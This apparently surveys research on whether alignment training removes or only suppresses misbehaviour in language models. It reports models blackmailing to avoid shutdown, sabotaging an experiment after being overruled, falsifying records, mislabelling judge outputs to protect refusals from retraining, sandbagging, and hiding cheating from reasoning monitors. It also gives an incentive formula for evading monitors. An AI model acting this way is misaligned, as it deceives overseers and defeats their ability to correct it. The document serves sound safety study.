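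*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) shows that a test without this comparison can mislead. Marosi and Antal trained chess models without rewarding them for correct replies to check. When they added those rewards, the models reached a set level of skill with less than 1 percent of the data that a new model needed, or 3 to 8 percent counting the steps needed to restart training. The rest of their chess training had already taught the models most of what they needed, but someone who saw only the rapid improvement might conclude that they had once had the skill and hidden it.

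To check that the models weren't just quick to learn anything, Marosi and Antal also taught them a scrambled version of the rule. The two rules were about equally hard for new models to learn, but the trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one. A similar control would help with sycophancy. If a repaired model relearned flattery quickly but was slow to learn an arbitrary habit of similar difficulty, general ease of training couldn't explain the difference. Knowledge of flattery from pretraining still could, so a comparison with a model that had never been sycophantic would still be needed.

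*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compared how quickly a model relearned associations that had faded with how quickly it learned matched associations that were new to it. The model relearned the faded associations faster in all three runs. It showed no such advantage on associations for which it had previously practised a different answer, so practice with the question didn't explain the result. In a test of sycophancy, the equivalent control would be a model that had trained on the same prompts but learned a different bad habit.

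Natural sycophancy is hard to test by comparing a model that once had the habit with one that never did, because every base model that Yao and colleagues tested already deferred to users. Researchers could follow Lee and colleagues' approach with Korean by training two small models from scratch and removing deferential conversations from one model's data. They would then train both models on lightly edited versions of their own answers, and afterwards on the same set of flattering answers. If the originally sycophantic model relapsed after far fewer flattering examples than the other model needed to become sycophantic, the edits had only suppressed the habit.

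## Results from deployed models

Most of the experiments so far used small open models, and in many of them researchers had planted the misbehaviour. AI companies work with much larger models and with faults that nobody intended. Some have published the results of trying to correct those faults. These results are the evidence closest to everyday practice, but they are hard to interpret because a company preparing a product rarely changes one thing at a time.

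### Training Claude not to blackmail

Anthropic has published the most direct test. In 2025 it reported that models from across the industry, including its own Claude 4, sometimes did serious harm as autonomous agents in fictional dilemmas. In one scenario, the model learns from company emails that the employee about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models used the affair to blackmail the employee.

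In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe their attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured it with three honeypots, test scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average.

For training, the researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios. Each gave the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI system. They sampled answers, used a judge model to discard those in which the assistant misbehaved, and used about 10,000 of the rest for supervised fine-tuning.

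Every training example showed the assistant turning down an opportunity much like those in the tests, yet the misalignment rate fell only to 15 percent. This is probably partly because filtering has less effect when most samples already pass. Filtering by the scores of Anthropic's preference model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how to behave in such situations. Any model that filters its own answers may have the same problem.

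The researchers then added an instruction about values to the system prompt before sampling, discarded the bad answers as before, and removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction was three sentences long and described an agent that thinks carefully, opposes deception, argues openly against unjust rules and leaves final decisions to people. Training on the resulting answers cut the misalignment rate to about 3 percent.

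Google DeepMind researchers also found filtering disappointing. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Gemini trained with SFT but not reinforcement learning. It had three unwanted traits: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in Anthropic's scenario. For the last two, they found small sets of prompts where replacing the answers with those of another teacher model removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. The traits seemed to come largely from the model that had written the training answers, and to be passed on even through answers that looked harmless.

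That result concerns off-model data. A developer who trains a model on its own answers can't switch teachers but can change the prompt, as Kutasov and colleagues did.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues also built a second dataset, "difficult advice", that looked much less like the tests. In this dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act on a larger share of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why people should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

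The researchers made the dataset as follows:

1. Claude drafts a scenario based on a section of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and act.
2. Claude revises the scenario to make it more realistic.
3. Claude answers it, with an instruction in the system prompt that encourages answers in line with the constitution.
4. A new instance of Claude reads the exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrites the answer to match the section as closely as possible.

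| Training data | Amount of text | Misalignment on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Filtered answers to similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, sampled with the values instruction | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 2 | – | 2% |
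| Difficult advice without step 4 | – | 19% |

The advice data matched the best result from the similar scenarios with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Almost all of the improvement depended on the final rewrite. Without it, training on the answers barely changed behaviour on the honeypots, even though the model that wrote them had an instruction about the constitution. When the training scenarios resembled the test, an instruction during sampling was enough to improve behaviour.

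The advice data also improved behaviour more broadly, and the model trained on it had the best overall score on Kutasov and colleagues' automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misalignment on the parts of the assessment that were unlike the training data. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a product, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios like these. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

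This is strong evidence of suppression in a deployed model. It also shows that training on a test can leave the developer worse off, because they lose a way to detect the problem without having fixed it.

### How light was the successful edit?

The two methods that worked probably went beyond light editing. With the values instruction, the model wrote a new answer to a changed prompt instead of editing an existing one, much as in consistency training, and the new answer may have shared little wording with the one it would have given otherwise. In the advice dataset, Claude edited its own answers to match the constitution as closely as possible, a goal that encourages heavy rewriting. Kutasov and colleagues don't measure how much of the original wording remained.

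The text was still close to the model's own. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and rewrote the advice answers because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to this kind of misalignment. The improvement therefore didn't depend on a stronger editor, unlike the gains from GPT-4 Turbo's revisions in the CLAIR experiment.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reasons given in the answers. The ordinary filtered answers and those sampled with the values instruction all turned down the unethical option, but the second group more often explained the decision in terms of ethics and values. In one ordinary answer, an assistant that inspects fishing boats mentions its integrity in a single sentence and otherwise discusses vessel safety. In an answer sampled with the values instruction for a different scenario, the assistant calls the proposed change a falsification of records and plans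 to challenge an unfair performance measure through proper channels. In both datasets, the explanations appeared in the answers themselves because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning.

Length is another possible explanation, because answers that give reasons tend to be longer and so provide more text to learn from. The total amount of text can't explain the result, since the smallest dataset did as well as the largest. The researchers also repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results. Based on the reported totals, transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens without the values instruction and at most about 3,600 with it. But much of each transcript is the scenario, so the answers could differ in length by a larger percentage. A control with equally long answers that discussed something irrelevant would settle the question.

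Outside information certainly contributed. The values instruction was short, but while rewriting, Claude also had available the relevant section of the constitution, Anthropic's detailed account of how it wants Claude to behave. Removing step 4 removed both the second draft and the section used to write it, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A useful comparison would have Claude rewrite its answers with no instruction except to improve them.

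The mathematics of training suggests a further reason. Light edits to answers that already decline the unethical option would change very little, because the originals have few visible faults. Sampling under a values instruction changes the probabilities throughout the answer, so the model has more to learn from. Consistent with this explanation, Kutasov and colleagues found that placing an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers during training lowered misalignment further. The instruction makes good answers less likely, so training on them changes the model more.

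After training on the advice data, the model still considered blackmail. In one transcript, it lists five options, starting with a threat to expose the affair. It rejects the threat as manipulative and unethical and decides to accept the shutdown. Before training, models that chose blackmail often called it an ethical grey area. So the training changed how the model weighed the option. An honest model can also recognise an opportunity for blackmail, so considering it isn't evidence that the disposition survived.

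### Documents, stories and later training

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and included very little autonomous tool use. They think that in unfamiliar situations it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, including those in science fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the researchers gave the AI in one sabotage scenario a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour evidently depended on the name.

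They therefore also tried to change these underlying expectations. They trained a base model on documents that other models had written to resemble ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts about the constitution. They also included stories about AI characters that behave well, though not stories about blackmail. With a large, well-built collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The model learned the constitution's contents better from these documents than from the same information written as questions and answers.

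To test whether the gains would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. The baseline had only general SFT. The other three were trained on constitutional documents and then each given a different kind of SFT, either general, on harmless behaviour, or on questions about Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning. The models that started better aligned kept their advantage, and alignment improved further during the run.

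This result is welcome, but it was a mild test of durability because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, pushing in the same direction as the earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They also didn't test their models by retraining them on examples of misbehaviour, which He and colleagues did with their repaired models. The models still gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", which suggests that training had not fully connected the intended character to the model's own behaviour.

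The last experiment tested on-policy training directly. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to reinforcement learning environments in which users made harmful requests. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were not useful for them. Misalignment on the honeypots fell faster with these additions, so even irrelevant variety in the prompts seems to help a correction generalize.

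### What newer Claude models still did

Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the original blackmail tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) then looked for new failures in models from six companies, including the newer Claude models. The researchers wrote fictional scenarios, had an automated auditor play them out, and refined the ones that produced worrying behavior.

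In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and objects to an experiment that will remove another model's ability to report on itself. The project lead overrules the objection. Some models interfered anyway by pausing the experiment or altering its files. In another scenario, the founder of a failing startup asks the model to hide the record of a suspicious payment. The first two columns below show counts out of 20 runs.

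| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Altered the financial records | Gave a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 74.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | not reported | not reported | 85.6% |

The Claude models always told the team what they had done to the experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Several other companies' models altered the financial records in most runs, and DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20. Twenty runs per model are too few to rank the models. The search also concentrated on particular models, so a low count may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would have triggered the behavior in that model.

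The last column comes from a simpler experiment, in which a model judged whether another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had followed its operator's instructions. Sonnet had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, for instance because the work supported mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". But the judge was also told that transcripts with this label would be used as negative examples to train future models not to refuse in this way. Most Claude judges then usually gave the wrong label, and in some cases they acknowledged the refusal in their written reasoning and explained that the correct label would do harm.

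When Lynch and colleagues reversed the warning, so that the label "compliant" would discourage the refusals, wrong labels fell from 85.6 to 16.7 percent for Mythos Preview and from 74.4 to 3.3 percent for Opus 4.8. A stricter definition of compliance reduced wrong labels to 6.7 percent for Mythos Preview, which then mostly declined to give a label. Even with an explicit option to decline, the Claude judges gave wrong labels 4.4 to 26.7 percent of the time. Judges from other companies rarely gave wrong labels, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

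These failures differ from blackmail because in the mislabelling experiment, and often in the sabotage scenario, the model acts on an ethical judgment it has no authority to act on. Training a model to reason about ethics could conceivably encourage this, although the constitution forbids such behaviour. Lynch and colleagues did not test a Claude model without the new training, so it is just as possible that earlier models would have behaved the same way or worse.

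The mislabelling also matters when a model filters or edits its own training data. A model could deliberately preserve a behaviour by approving answers that show it, and the developer would receive a dataset that looks clean. A model is unlikely to protect flattery this way, but it might protect a disposition it treats as a moral commitment.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o and GPT-5

The best-known failure of this kind in a product involved sycophancy. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

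OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model for answers users had given a thumbs-up. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

If that is right, the earlier training had restrained a tendency towards sycophancy without removing it, and the tendency returned when the restraint weakened. But the reward based on user feedback may instead have taught the model to flatter. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would have had to give the same update to a model with no history of sycophancy.

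The episode also shows that standard tests can easily miss a change in disposition. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. No test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the other results.

OpenAI restored the old version, so it did not need to repair the new one. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training methods and system prompts as a longer-term solution. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the resulting method for the next generation of models, which was on-policy training with a graded reward. OpenAI took conversations representative of real use, had the model answer them, scored each answer for sycophancy and used the score as the reward.

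On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. OpenAI also measured a random sample of answers from real traffic in an early trial, and found that sycophancy was 69 percent less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users.

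Figures from real traffic are more informative than those from the fixed test, because the test resembles the conversations used in training. The fast model scored 64 percent lower than GPT-4o on the test, and the reduction in real use was at least as large. The correction therefore seems to have extended to ordinary conversations on whatever topics users raised.

How much of the improvement came from the sycophancy reward is unknown, because GPT-5 was a new model with different training throughout, and OpenAI published no version trained without that reward. OpenAI also didn't say whether it used the same scoring method for the reward and the measurement. If so, a model that had learned to flatter in ways the scorer missed would look less sycophantic than it was. OpenAI has replaced these models several times since August 2025, so the figures don't describe the models its users have now.

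### Deception in GPT-5

The same card describes an attempt to reduce deception. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't. To correct this, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks that lacked something essential, such as network access. In others, a browsing tool failed or the user asked about a missing image.

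| Situation in the test | Deceptive answers, o3 | Deceptive answers, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% |

All three tests closely match the training situations. OpenAI also used AbstentionBench, a public benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer because they have false premises or lack essential information. The improvement there was much smaller, with the model abstaining in 53 percent of the cases where it should have, compared with 44 percent for o3. Much of the training's effect may therefore be specific to the kinds of impossible task it covered, although the benchmark measures something slightly different from deception.

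Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), worked with OpenAI in 2025 to find out how well alignment training reduces it (*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, 2026). Apollo also examined GPT-5 before its release. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3 but still did so. It gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations, and it used forbidden tools after explicitly promising not to. It also deliberately did badly in tests when doing well would have meant losing some of its abilities. Deception depended heavily on how strongly the system prompt stated the model's goal.

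A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes a fall in bad behaviour on such tests hard to interpret. Lynch and colleagues looked for signs of recognition in models' written reasoning. In 12 of 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion did not make it behave better in this case. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that it did not.

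For this reason, Apollo Research argues that developers need more than evaluations. They should also be able to show that training never rewarded subversion, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly extended to the model's written reasoning. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, and developers read these for signs of cheating, so the training punished the visible signs of a fault.

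The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

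If those features track the amount of cheating, there were 126 cheating solutions at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while unmentioned cheating quadrupled.

Unusually, this report includes a comparison with a similar run in which the penalty did not apply to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning cheating at about the same rate, so the penalty on the reasoning is probably what made the model stop mentioning it. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

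The training was on-policy because the model wrote all the penalized text. Training a model on its own reasoning, with every mention of a planted hint deleted but the hinted answer left in place, would teach it much the same thing.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the underlying incentive. Suppose that breaking a rule raises a model's expected reward by g, that a monitor catches violations with probability q, and that the penalty is c. Breaking the rule then pays whenever

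g > q · c

In an invented example, a model gains 0.4 by breaking a rule and receives a penalty of 1 if caught, and a monitor catches half of all violations. The expected penalty is 0.5, so the model does better by obeying the rule. If it learns to hide violations and the monitor catches only a fifth, the expected penalty falls to 0.2 and the model does better by breaking the rule. Doubling the penalty would only make the two options equal. Baum points out that more training can therefore make a model less safe, because it also gives the model more practice at evading the monitor.

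Training on filtered or edited answers doesn't reward a model for succeeding by cheating, so it should create less pressure to hide it. But it still favours faults the filter can't detect. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers are good, 30 percent have a visible fault and 10 percent have a hidden one. Training that reproduced the filtered answers exactly would remove the visible faults and raise the share of good answers to 86 percent, but also raise the share with hidden faults to 14 percent.

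A model can also learn to behave well only when someone is watching. In *Training Natural Schemers*, an October 2026 study, researchers gave a model weak, seemingly harmless traits without showing it any examples of scheming. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only episodes in which the model was observed. The resulting model complied only when monitored. Standard behavioural tests did not always detect this, and nothing in the scored episodes distinguished the model from an aligned one.

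### Which change made the difference?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its most aligned model to date. One new test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI designed the test after an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeded its permission in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none.

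OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. The tasks came from everyday work, so this result is harder to dismiss than a score on a test designed to tempt the model into misbehaving.

Neither figure can show which training method helped, because OpenAI's improvements ranged from the mix of text in pretraining to how it graded answers in reinforcement learning. Sol is an earlier product, so comparing it with Astra doesn't isolate the effect of any one method. That would require a copy of Astra trained without the method. Companies seldom publish such a copy, because training one at full scale is expensive and has no commercial use. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments are valuable largely because the researchers trained many versions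 of one model and changed one dataset at a time.

Astra also became harder to monitor. OpenAI found that it was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations without being noticed and sometimes hid sabotage. If the flags on coding tasks depended partly on the model's written reasoning, some of the fall in flags could reflect fewer visible signs of misbehaviour rather than less misbehaviour, as in Google's accident. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, and that readers should consider the results together with evidence that the model can recognise tests.

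Outside researchers can sometimes supply the missing comparison by repeating a company's method on open models. In 2026 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness, improved behaviour on a range of alignment tests. It did not release the scenarios or the data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO. Each step used 32 prompts and 16 of the model's own answers to each prompt.

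The traits improved on subjects outside the training data and on separate alignment benchmarks, and the model also resisted prompts that told it to adopt a bad persona. This is some of the better evidence that on-policy training can change behavior beyond the situations it covers. But the effect was much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for those models, or that the newer models had less room to improve.
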